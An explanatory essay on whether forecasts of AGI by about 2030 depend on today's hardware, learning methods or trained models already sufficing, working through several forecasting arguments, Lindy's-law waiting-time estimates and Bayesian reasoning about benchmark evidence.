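# Does the case for near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI) rest on a substrate that already exists?

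## What does it mean to say that the substrate for AGI already exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans across roughly all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Some researchers expect it in decades and some within a few years, and in 2026 several prominent people said it had already arrived. Many who expect it soon believe, sometimes without saying so, that the foundation for AGI, or its substrate, exists today in the form of computers, learning methods or trained models. The substrate claim is that this foundation exists, or very nearly does, so only scale, engineering or better use remains.

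In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued over this in a written exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. He himself put the chance that the AI companies' current work would get there by then below 4%. After several rounds he still could not see why they differed, and asked, "Where do you get the confidence that the core algos are basically here already"? ("Algos" are algorithms, here the procedures by which a mind learns and reasons.) Demski answered that people can already talk to a computer as they would to a human, and he expected "more of the same" to deal with much of what was missing. Benson-Tilsen had started by presuming the opposite, that a piece of silicon does not contain the ideas behind general intelligence, just as a pile of steel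 is not a bridge.

Owning steel, knowing how to design a bridge and having a bridge are different situations, and the substrate claim has a version for each.

### Hardware, method and model

In the hardware sense, the claim means that existing machines have enough computing power to train and run an AGI. In the method sense, it means that known architectures (the layouts of neural networks) and training procedures are enough to build one, given more scale and refinement. In the model sense, it means that trained models already have the needed abilities, and people only need to draw them out.

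Suppose a pharmacist wants a computer to read doctors' handwriting. If the computer is fast enough but nobody has written a program that can learn handwriting, the substrate exists in the hardware sense but not in the method sense, and the pharmacist has to wait for an invention. Once someone writes the program, the substrate exists in the method sense too, but it doesn't yet exist in the model sense because the program hasn't learned from any prescriptions. The pharmacist now needs examples and computer time. After training, the program can read almost any handwriting, so the substrate exists in the model sense as well. If the pharmacist has only told the program to file the scans by date, there will still be no readings, but a better instruction would produce them in a minute.

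If a trained model had every ability, the claim would also hold in the method and hardware senses, because a known procedure would have produced the model and existing machines would have run it. The method sense doesn't imply the hardware sense, since a learning program can be sound and still need a hundred times more computing power than anyone owns. Demski thinks investment in computing clusters cannot keep growing exponentially beyond 2030 without "something quite extreme", and that the yearly chance of a breakthrough therefore falls steeply if none has come by then.

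The method sense is also the hardest to pin down. Benson-Tilsen complained that calling today's approach "the right paradigm" for AGI may mean very little. Any AGI will be a computer program, so the theory of computation is also a right paradigm, but nobody can work out from it which program to write. Under Demski's stricter definition, a paradigm is right if it is adequate to the task given reasonable time, talent and other resources. This excludes the theory of computation, but it doesn't specify how much new thinking talented people may contribute before the result is a different paradigm.

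### How developers make and use a large language model

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training begins with text prediction. Developers give it passages of human writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that did come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Whatever helps with prediction, from grammar to chemistry, can end up in the weights. According to Demski, this stage can bring a model only to the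 level of what humans can write in bulk.

A pure text predictor is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further to follow instructions. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to imitate their preferences, and the LLM learns to produce answers that this model rates highly. OpenAI used this procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. At best, such training raises the limit on the quality of an LLM's answers to the best that people can recognise, which is often better than what they can write.

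The next addition was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which came with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The model works through a problem in writing, often at length, and a program checks the final answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. Developers then train the model to reason more like the attempts that succeeded. Demski thinks this training could lead to performance far above the human level, because a program can confirm answers that no human could have found, and expects some of the gain to carry over to tasks that a program can't check.

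Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so a model can use what it reads during a conversation but doesn't store it in the weights. Much of the remaining engineering goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a harness feature added for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September 2026, that lets the model keep notes when a job involves more text than it can take in at once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, a harness or light training.

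This history suggests that the boundary of the method sense is rather flexible. Demski counts instruction training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as two "pivots" within a few years, and expects more. Someone who believed in 2021 that text prediction and scale would be enough could call both refinements, but a sceptic could as fairly call them missing ideas that somebody had to find.

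### Definitions of AGI

How much is still missing also depends on what AGI means. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people variously define it by benchmark scores, internal workings, economic impact or "vibes".

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard splits this into two conditions: competence across different kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without a human directing every action. The definition doesn't specify how a system must acquire its skills, so a company could in principle meet it by training a model on one profession after another, however much data that took. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney,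 objects to this standard because economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and because the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement.

In a 2019 paper, which a speaker at AI Engineer summarises, François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. In keeping with this definition, the solver of a puzzle gets a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule and must then apply the rule to a new case. A model that had mastered every profession by training on vast amounts of data could meet OpenAI's standard and still do badly on Chollet's if it needed as much data to learn a new one.

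Benson-Tilsen's definition is more demanding still. An earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does, by working out how to discover things, discovering a great deal that way, and using the knowledge to make powerful artefacts. A narrow program that discovered how to build objects atom by atom might be just as dangerous, but Benson-Tilsen would not call it AGI. The definition centres on originality, or what Benson-Tilsen calls "originary" thinking, which means forming an idea oneself instead of copying it, whether or not others had it first. Benson-Tilsen's example is that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and learn the word afterwards.

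The method sense is easiest to defend under OpenAI's definition, because many jobs contain parts that a program can check and a model can therefore practise. Under Chollet's, fixed weights are a problem unless a model can learn within the conversation or with notes in the harness. Under Benson-Tilsen's, good work on familiar jobs is only weak evidence, since a system might do it with ideas it took from people.

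Even the two parties to the 2025 exchange did not agree on what "AGI" means. Demski wanted to call the LLMs of the time AGI, because they are far more general than a chess program, and to reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems that can do almost anything better than humans. Benson-Tilsen refused, because half of the argument was about whether current systems were generally intelligent at all. Demski's high probability is therefore for artificial superintelligence, the more demanding of the two terms as Demski uses them.

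### The claims that AGI has already arrived

If AGI is already here, the model sense is true and the question is largely settled. Chen, Belkin and two other academics (2026) argued roughly this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February. They use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Erika Johnson recounts for the University of California, they then consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The Turing-test level, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in writing, requires ordinary conversation and literacy. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that leading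 LLMs have reached the expert level, and that it would be unfair to require revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They also argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads.

The Comment leaves out autonomy, which OpenAI's definition includes, and learning efficiency, which Chollet's includes. In passages that readers of the philosophy site Daily Nous quote under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the Comment concedes that LLMs do not set themselves goals, but replies that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. It also concedes that LLMs need far more data than children, but replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. That reply is fair about chess but weak about learning new things, because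 the slow learner will also take years longer to master the next game.

Philosophers on the same site found other faults. Daniel Story noticed that the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do but later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin objected to the reliance on behaviour, because a large enough look-up table could in principle answer every typed question correctly and nobody would call it intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's replies, he argued, we rightly rely on knowing that a human brain produced them. A defender of the Comment can answer that the replies are what matter for most practical purposes. But a similar point in Benson-Tilsen's essay has practical consequences. A person who talks well about an abstract branch of mathematics can almost certainly recognise its structures in a new setting, while the same sentences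 from an LLM do not support that inference. Testing an LLM on familiar questions therefore reveals less about how it will handle unfamiliar ones than the same test would for a human.

Some critics thought the authors had changed the subject. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were equivalent, and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses them of giving AGI a different meaning from its historical one.

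Later in February, a programmer posted *AGI is Here* on the forum LessWrong, a nearly pure statement of the model sense. Its criteria are the ability to think, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, then the newest models, could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but the programmer blamed their harnesses more than the models themselves. One commenter preferred to call AGI "latent". Another replied that continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, requires a change of architecture and will not come from scale. If that is right, the simplest form of the method sense is also false.

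The most prominent claims came in September. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and guessed that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model. Neither claim appeared in the launch text. It is unclear which standard Brockman had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes the phrase to the Charter, but it comes from a different OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Brockman's emphasis on how fast Astra gets through spreadsheets and forms fits the Charter better. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step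 workflows, both clear advances on its predecessor. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages cannot establish that Astra outperforms people at most work.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* reported that on an earlier occasion, in March, the standard had been an AI that could run a company. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. The Next Web called these ties a reason for the boldness of Huang's claim, but not proof that it was false. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, complained of "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply but objects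 that several of the ten requirements for AGI in one of his bets look more like superintelligence.

The researchers who disagreed with Brockman did so for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, held Astra to the standard of all human cognitive capabilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would disprove the claim under Walsh's standard but would hardly matter under the Charter's, which says "most" rather than "all". Rebecca Johnson declined to apply any standard because Johnson considers none stable enough to support a verdict either way.

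ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, had the best claim to having set its standard in advance, and Astra had just done extremely well by it. On 96% of the levels, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called this meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most of what people have to learn.

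## Which arguments for near-term AGI need this claim?

People expect AGI within a few years for different reasons. If someone showed that LLMs can never become AGI, some of them would have to change their forecasts, while others could keep theirs almost unchanged. To find out which, it helps to list the premises of each argument, remove any that assume a substrate, and see whether the forecast still follows.

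### Continuing the trend

The most common argument extends the record of the past few years.

1. AI systems have become steadily more capable as developers used more computing power, better algorithms and longer reasoning.
2. Developers can keep increasing these inputs at a similar pace until about 2030.
3. Known methods will keep turning the inputs into ability until models reach AGI. *(Substrate premise, method sense.)*
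4. The abilities that tests measure are the ones AGI requires, or at least improve along with them.

Therefore AGI will probably arrive by about 2030.

In a typical version of the argument, developers use about four times as much computation each year to train their leading models, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends increase "effective" computation about twelvefold each year. Someone can accept these figures and the spending forecasts without accepting that AGI is near. The graph shows what the methods have done so far, and it would look the same if they could only reach a level just below AGI.

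The airspeed record is an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in May 2026 to defend extending trends. The record rose through three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. So a trend can outlast the method that started it, and a defender of the AI trend could weaken the third premise to say that known methods will be enough or that somebody will replace them promptly when they stop working. The argument would then depend partly on future inventors and less on the existing substrate.

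Alexander replies to people who expect the curve to flatten that every such curve eventually does, but forecasters are bad at guessing when. Year after year, official forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, and it didn't. He picked such cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that people can call the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do. For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, he recommends assuming even odds that it will last as long again as it already has. Dating the AI trend from 2019, he gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The same rule gives about 36% by the end of 2030. If the trend is dated from o1 in September 2024 instead, the chance that it ends within two years rises to almost one half.

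He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level. That seems right for a sceptic who claims to know where progress will stop, but one who only allows that there may be a limit is claiming less than someone who extrapolates the trend.

Some forecasters extrapolate revenue instead of test scores. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this some weight but add that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI. The extrapolation still depends on the method premise, though less obviously. Customers will not pay anything like $100 trillion a year unless the products can do a very large share of the world's work, so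 the extrapolation assumes that somebody will know how to make such products.

The premise about tests also has critics. A podcast episode that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, names the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Clean tasks have clear instructions and a clear measure of success. To study messy tasks, researchers have had models run a simulated vending-machine business, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If progress on clean tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones, the measured trend could continue for years without leading to AGI.

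Without the method premise, the argument no longer gives a date for AGI. It still supports a forecast of much better AI, at least on the kinds of task where models are already improving, and such improvement could be enough to change many jobs.

### Much of intelligence for little effort

A related argument was already circulating in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It drew on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, and its median date was about 2030.

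1. A fairly simple network, trained only to predict text, can hold a conversation, write stories and produce working code.
2. Researchers got this far in a few years, often by trying things whose success they could not explain.
3. The rest of intelligence will yield to more effort of the same kind. *(Substrate premise, method sense.)*

Therefore AGI is probably not far off.

The surprise behind it is understandable. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, and only the text carries over from one fragment to the next. Any such model will fail to divide numbers in a single step if they are long enough. Yet this limited design could already do many things that people had thought required general intelligence. Having the model write out its intermediate steps was a simple remedy, because the text then serves as working memory. Advocates in 2022 expected a lot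 from this remedy, and o1 proved them right two years later.

To say that researchers have captured "much" of intelligence, one needs some idea of the whole. People tend to list the parts they notice, such as conversation and arithmetic, and may leave out whatever lets a child work out for itself what a chair is. If the missing part is of a different kind, the speed at which researchers found the rest is a poor guide to how long it will take to find the missing part.

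The same disagreement comes up over rival architectures. Most LLMs are transformers, an architecture from 2017, but several different designs do about as well at a similar size. An advocate concludes that the details of the architecture hardly matter, and that progress would continue even if one design reached its limits. But we would also expect similar performance if all these designs shared a limitation, for instance because they all learn by predicting the same text.

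Even without the premise that the remaining abilities will yield to similar effort, past progress is a reason to be humble about forecasts. Few people in 2016 expected a text predictor to write working code, so the feeling that some other ability must be decades away deserves less trust than it used to get. This is a good reason to spread a forecast over many dates, including some near ones, but not to be confident that AGI will arrive by 2030.

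### AI that does AI research

Other people think that LLMs will not have to become AGI, because they will help to invent it.

1. AI systems will soon be able to do most or all of the work of AI researchers. *(Substrate premise, method or model sense, but for research ability only.)*
2. There is enough computing power to run many of these systems and the experiments they propose. *(Substrate premise, hardware sense.)*
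3. They will find whatever AGI still lacks much faster than people would alone.

Therefore AGI will follow soon after.

In this argument, LLMs could help people build AGI without becoming AGI themselves. To refute it, a critic would have to show not only that LLMs lack some ingredient of general intelligence, but also that they lack something they need to find that ingredient.

The first premise is more demanding if it says "all" rather than "most". Researchers invented the transformer, so a system that can do all of their work must be able to come up with ideas of that kind, which would make it close to an AGI already. The premise is easier to believe if it says "most", but then the work left to people limits how much faster research can go. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the usual time. If AI did only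 50%, it would take half the usual time.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts the demanding version. At the start of 2025 its author gave a 25% chance that AI would be capable of fully automating AI research by the start of 2029, and later that year lowered this to about 15%. The author thought a substantial speed-up might begin earlier, once models could complete tasks that take a person a month. Both estimates date from a period of scepticism about short timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts who were sceptical in 2025 suddenly began, in early 2026, to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

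Without the premise about research ability, AI is another tool that makes human researchers somewhat faster, and we have no special reason to expect the missing ideas soon. If computing power is the only constraint, machine researchers will have more ideas than anyone can test.

### A different algorithm on existing machines

The next argument begins by agreeing with the sceptics about LLMs.

1. The human brain is a general intelligence, so at least one algorithm for general intelligence exists.
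2. Its starting design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit into the genome, and yet people with this one design have learned farming, physics and rocketry.
3. LLMs do not use this algorithm and will not reach AGI.
4. Existing computers could train and run it. *(Substrate premise, hardware sense.)*
5. Somebody may well find it soon.

Therefore AGI could arrive soon, and with little warning.

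This argument rejects the substrate claim in both the method and the model senses, so its supporters can see LLMs fail repeatedly and be no less worried. In the boldest version, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, even for training, and a small team could get from the first impressive results to something far beyond human ability. There would be little warning because nobody would have to build a data centre first. If existing hardware were not enough, the discovery would be followed by a long construction programme, which other people would probably notice.

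The argument is weakest on when AGI will arrive. Neuroscientists have long had dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is computing, and none has led to a machine that can do what the cortex does. One reason to expect this to change in the next five years is that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's learning have only recently become cheap, so many more people can now try their ideas at full size. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a forecasting method that relies on something similar. The forecaster estimates from the brain how much computation AGI would take, then predicts that AGI will arrive when people have that much. But this works only if someone finds the right algorithm at about the same time as the hardware becomes available.

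### How long until the next big idea?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander proposed a way to estimate a date for the unknown idea. He thinks LLMs may well be enough for AGI, but assumes for the sake of argument that they are not.

1. AGI requires one more advance, as large as the LLM (which he dates to 2017) or as large as modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers (2010).
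2. The time since the last such advance is a fair guide to the wait for the next.
3. AI companies can exploit the advance quickly because they already have the computing power. *(Substrate premise, hardware sense.)*

Therefore, even if LLMs are a dead end, there is a 25% chance that the necessary advance will come within three to five years.

The second premise applies Lindy's Law, which Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes as the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Alexander illustrates it with two geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on signs that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. It would be sensible to wait beside the second.

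The rule can be derived in a few steps. Suppose that advances arrive at a constant rate of r per year, but nobody knows r. If r is the true rate, the chance of seeing no advance for a years is e^(−ra). Begin by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After a years without an advance, multiply the weight of each rate by e^(−ra), which leaves very little on the high rates, and rescale so that the weights add up to one. The result is a probability density of a·e^(−ra). The chance of waiting more than t further years is then the average of e^(−rt) over this density:

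∫ a·e^(−ra)·e^(−rt) dr = a/(a + t), with r running from zero to infinity.

The chance that the wait has ended reaches 25% when a/(a + t) falls to three quarters, which happens at t = a/3. Counting from the LLM, nine years ago, that is three more years. Counting from deep learning, sixteen years ago, it is five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five. The chance reaches 50% after nine and sixteen more years, respectively.

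Alexander's figures cover only the shorter waits that his formula allows. The same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as big as the LLM, and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 81. The average wait is infinite. Sceptics and advocates who accept the rule therefore have to take seriously both AGI in the early 2030s and AGI in the 2050s.

#### Who chose the landmarks?

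Alexander's full list has six entries: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), deep learning (2010), the LLM (2017), training on human feedback (2022) and reasoning in writing (2024). He had to decide which of them were comparable with the idea that AGI might need. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula that allows for more than one past event. If the earliest of n landmarks was T years ago, the chance of no further one within t years is (1 + t/T)^(−n). With a single landmark, this is the same as Alexander's rule. The table applies the formula to several selections from his list, counting from 2026 and taking "1950s" to mean 1955.

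| Landmarks counted as comparable | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in writing | 0.7 | 2 |
| Deep learning and the LLM | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| The LLM | 3 | 9 |
| All six | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Deep learning | 5.3 | 16 |
| Networks with several layers, and deep learning | 9.1 | 24 |

The 25% point ranges from eight months to nine years, depending on what one thinks AGI is missing. The estimates near the top of the table suit someone who believes it needs only another improvement in training, but for someone who believes it needs a new foundation, the bottom row applies and Alexander's five years is too short.

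The rule's forecast also depends on when it is applied. In 2018, a year after the LLM, the rule would have given a 25% chance of an equally large advance within four months and a 50% chance within a year. Alexander lists nothing of that size since. One miss doesn't refute a rule that is only meant to do well on average, but it suggests that applying the rule at a single date tells us little.

#### Is this the right starting assumption?

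The formula depends on treating all rates as equally likely at the outset, including rates very close to zero. Ord shows that if we know the rate is above some minimum, the long tail eventually disappears. It also disappears if the yearly chance of an advance grows exponentially. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, so one could argue that the wait should be shorter than the rule implies. But the easiest discoveries usually come first, which would lengthen the wait. Alexander thinks the two effects roughly cancel in most fields, but that in AI the growth in researchers will outweigh the difficulty of later discoveries, so he regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

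Caves (2008), a physicist, criticizes the same formula in *Predicting future duration from present age*. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. Caves shows that once we know how old a thing is, any forecast of its future must come from what we already believed about how long such things last. The formula is correct for one particular belief, that the chance of lasting longer than T years is proportional to 1/T, and Caves recommends it only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales. In his baseball example, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and in 1996 the formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each of 30 clubs had an equal chance every year would have given 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second estimate was better founded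 because it used a fact about baseball.

AI research has time scales of this kind. It takes years to train a researcher or build a data centre, and many forecasters expect the growth of computing power to slow around 2030. Sevilla and Erdil add that their rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Decades of unsuccessful work on the brain's algorithm give a sceptic such a reason.

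Alexander says that companies will not risk looking for a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale, and that if the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals. But if the companies with the most resources have hardly been looking, nine years without a successor is weak evidence about how hard a successor is to find. The estimate of a few months therefore needs separate support, and Alexander doesn't name a proposal that might work.

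#### Does invention mean rapid use?

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they have now done so, so a company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could immediately give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. His argument needs a substrate because it assumes that the new method will run well on the chips companies bought for LLMs, and that there are enough of them. If putting the new idea to use took another five years, the 25% point for an LLM-sized advance would move from three years to eight.

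AGI might require two new ideas rather than one. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least two advances within t years is the square of t/(a + t). For advances the size of the LLM, this chance reaches 25% after nine years, compared with three years for a single advance. For advances the size of deep learning, it reaches 25% after sixteen years.

So Alexander's argument holds even if the claim is completely false in the method sense, but the three-to-five-year figure holds only if a single idea is missing, his landmarks are the right ones, and existing hardware suits whatever comes next. His broader point is harder to rebut. Even if LLMs are not enough, a sceptic needs a further reason to conclude that AGI is decades away.

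### How far a forecast depends on the method

All five arguments can contribute to a single forecast. Let S stand for the method sense of the substrate claim, and let "soon" mean by the end of 2030. Then

P(AGI soon) = P(S) × P(AGI soon | S) + P(not S) × P(AGI soon | not S),

where P is a probability and the upright bar means "given". Trend extrapolation and the 2022 argument mostly concern the first product. The different algorithm and Alexander's waiting time belong to the second. Automated research contributes to both, since it could refine the known methods or replace them.

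The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. They assume a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if S is true. The other 30% covers the possibility that the methods are sound but need more computing power or time than will be available by then, which is how the table accounts for the hardware sense of "substrate".

| P(S) | If P(AGI soon given not S) is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
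|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| 40% | 29% | 34% | 46% |
| 70% | 50% | 52% | 58% |

For someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is almost impossible without the known methods, the forecast rises from 9% to 50% as P(S) goes from 10% to 70%. For someone in the right-hand column, it rises only from 34% to 58%. The increase is proportional to the difference between the probability of AGI if S is true and the probability if S is false, so S matters less to people who think AGI could come soon even if S is false.

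Alexander's rule can be used to choose a column. Under this rule, the chance of at least one more advance as large as the LLM within four years is 4/13, or about 31%. The chance of AGI in that time falls to 18% if turning the advance into AGI takes two years, and to about 9% if AGI needs two such advances but there is no delay. These figures all assume that the next large advance will be the right one. The right-hand column is therefore close to the most his argument can justify for an LLM-sized gap, unless research speeds up.

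The formula also helps analyze the disagreement between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. If the chance of AGI soon is 70% when S is true and 10% when it is false, Demski's 60% implies a P(S) of about 83%. If we keep the 70% and read Benson-Tilsen's 4% as an upper limit on the formula's first product alone, it implies a P(S) below 6%. Neither has to accept these conditional probabilities, and Benson-Tilsen might well reject the 70%. But unless their conditional probabilities are very different, the gap between their forecasts implies a large disagreement about S.

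The boundary of the method sense is flexible, so two people can also classify the same future differently and assign different values to P(S), yet still agree about the chance of AGI by 2030.

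## What would count as evidence for or against it?

Demski and Benson-Tilsen had seen the same models, yet their forecasts imply very different values of P(S). An observation should change P(S) only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, we convert P(S) into odds, meaning P(S) divided by P(not S), and multiply:

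odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the observation may be.

### A test score and an unfamiliar job

Suppose someone gives the method sense a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. A model then gets an excellent score on a mathematics test after its developers have trained it on thousands of similar problems. Such a score might have a 95% chance if known methods can lead to AGI and a 90% chance if they can't, because so much training is probably enough either way. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 1.06, raises the probability from 40% to 41%.

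Suppose instead that testers have the model run a small theatre's bookings for three months, a job nobody trained it for, and it does well. If this result had a 60% chance of happening if S is true and a 10% chance if S is false, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds of S rise from 2:3 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 40% to 80%. If AGI by the end of 2030 has a 70% chance when S is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the theatre result raises the forecast from 34% to 58%, while the test score alone raises it from 34% to 35%.

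Failing the mathematics test would halve the odds (0.05/0.10), and failing at the theatre would slightly more than halve them (0.40/0.90). So failing a test that developers train for can still count against the claim, even though passing it provides almost no support.

We can multiply the ratios of several observations only if they are independent. A model that can run a theatre's bookings can probably run a dentist's too, so we can't assign a ratio of 36 to success at both.

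### Contaminated tests and selected successes

The ratio also falls towards 1 if the model may have seen the answers. Training text includes many published tests and their solutions, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out, which researchers call contamination. Eleven mathematicians designed First Proof to prevent this. They chose ten problems that they had recently solved but not published, encrypted the solutions, and released the problems on 5 February 2026, eight days before the solutions (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). A model could not have copied a correct proof during those eight days, though it might still have benefited from practice on similar problems.

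Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter about the future of AI, took a similar precaution in one of ten forecasts for 2026, made that January. The forecast was about Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game. Cotra chose the sequel because models had probably memorised more about the original, and excluded any model trained on guides to the game. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in August. By then, models could play the game without help but were still well below a top player with 50 hours of practice.

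Companies also choose which successes to publish. OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve. Ten solutions from ten attempts would be much stronger evidence than ten from a thousand.

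Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, thinks the Riemann hypothesis escapes this objection. A mathematician at Anthropic proved this famous conjecture about prime numbers in November 2026, using the company's model Claude. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky says people had for decades named the problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. But a proof in 2026 might have been improbable whether or not S was true, and the likelihood ratio depends on how much more improbable it was if S was false. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that superintelligence is close, and also the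 possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that benchmarks can test the important abilities. Benchmark tasks have to be short, similar to each other and easy to score, and he thinks these features make a benchmark less indicative of general intelligence. Cotra expects much faster progress than he does, but also warns that many of the tasks in the January forecasts were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

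Marcus and two colleagues argue that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. That is correct, but success can still be evidence for it. A system with general intelligence can be much more likely to pass a hard test with new questions than a system without it.

### The missing update

People ask how likely a general intelligence would be to write working code, but forget the other half of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely a less general system would be to do so. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls the result a "missing update". When an LLM does something impressive, we are right to raise our estimate of how general it is, but we should also conclude that the behaviour "turns out to not require as much general intelligence as we thought". Chess programs, for example, beat the best human players by searching through enormous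 numbers of moves, yet could do nothing else.

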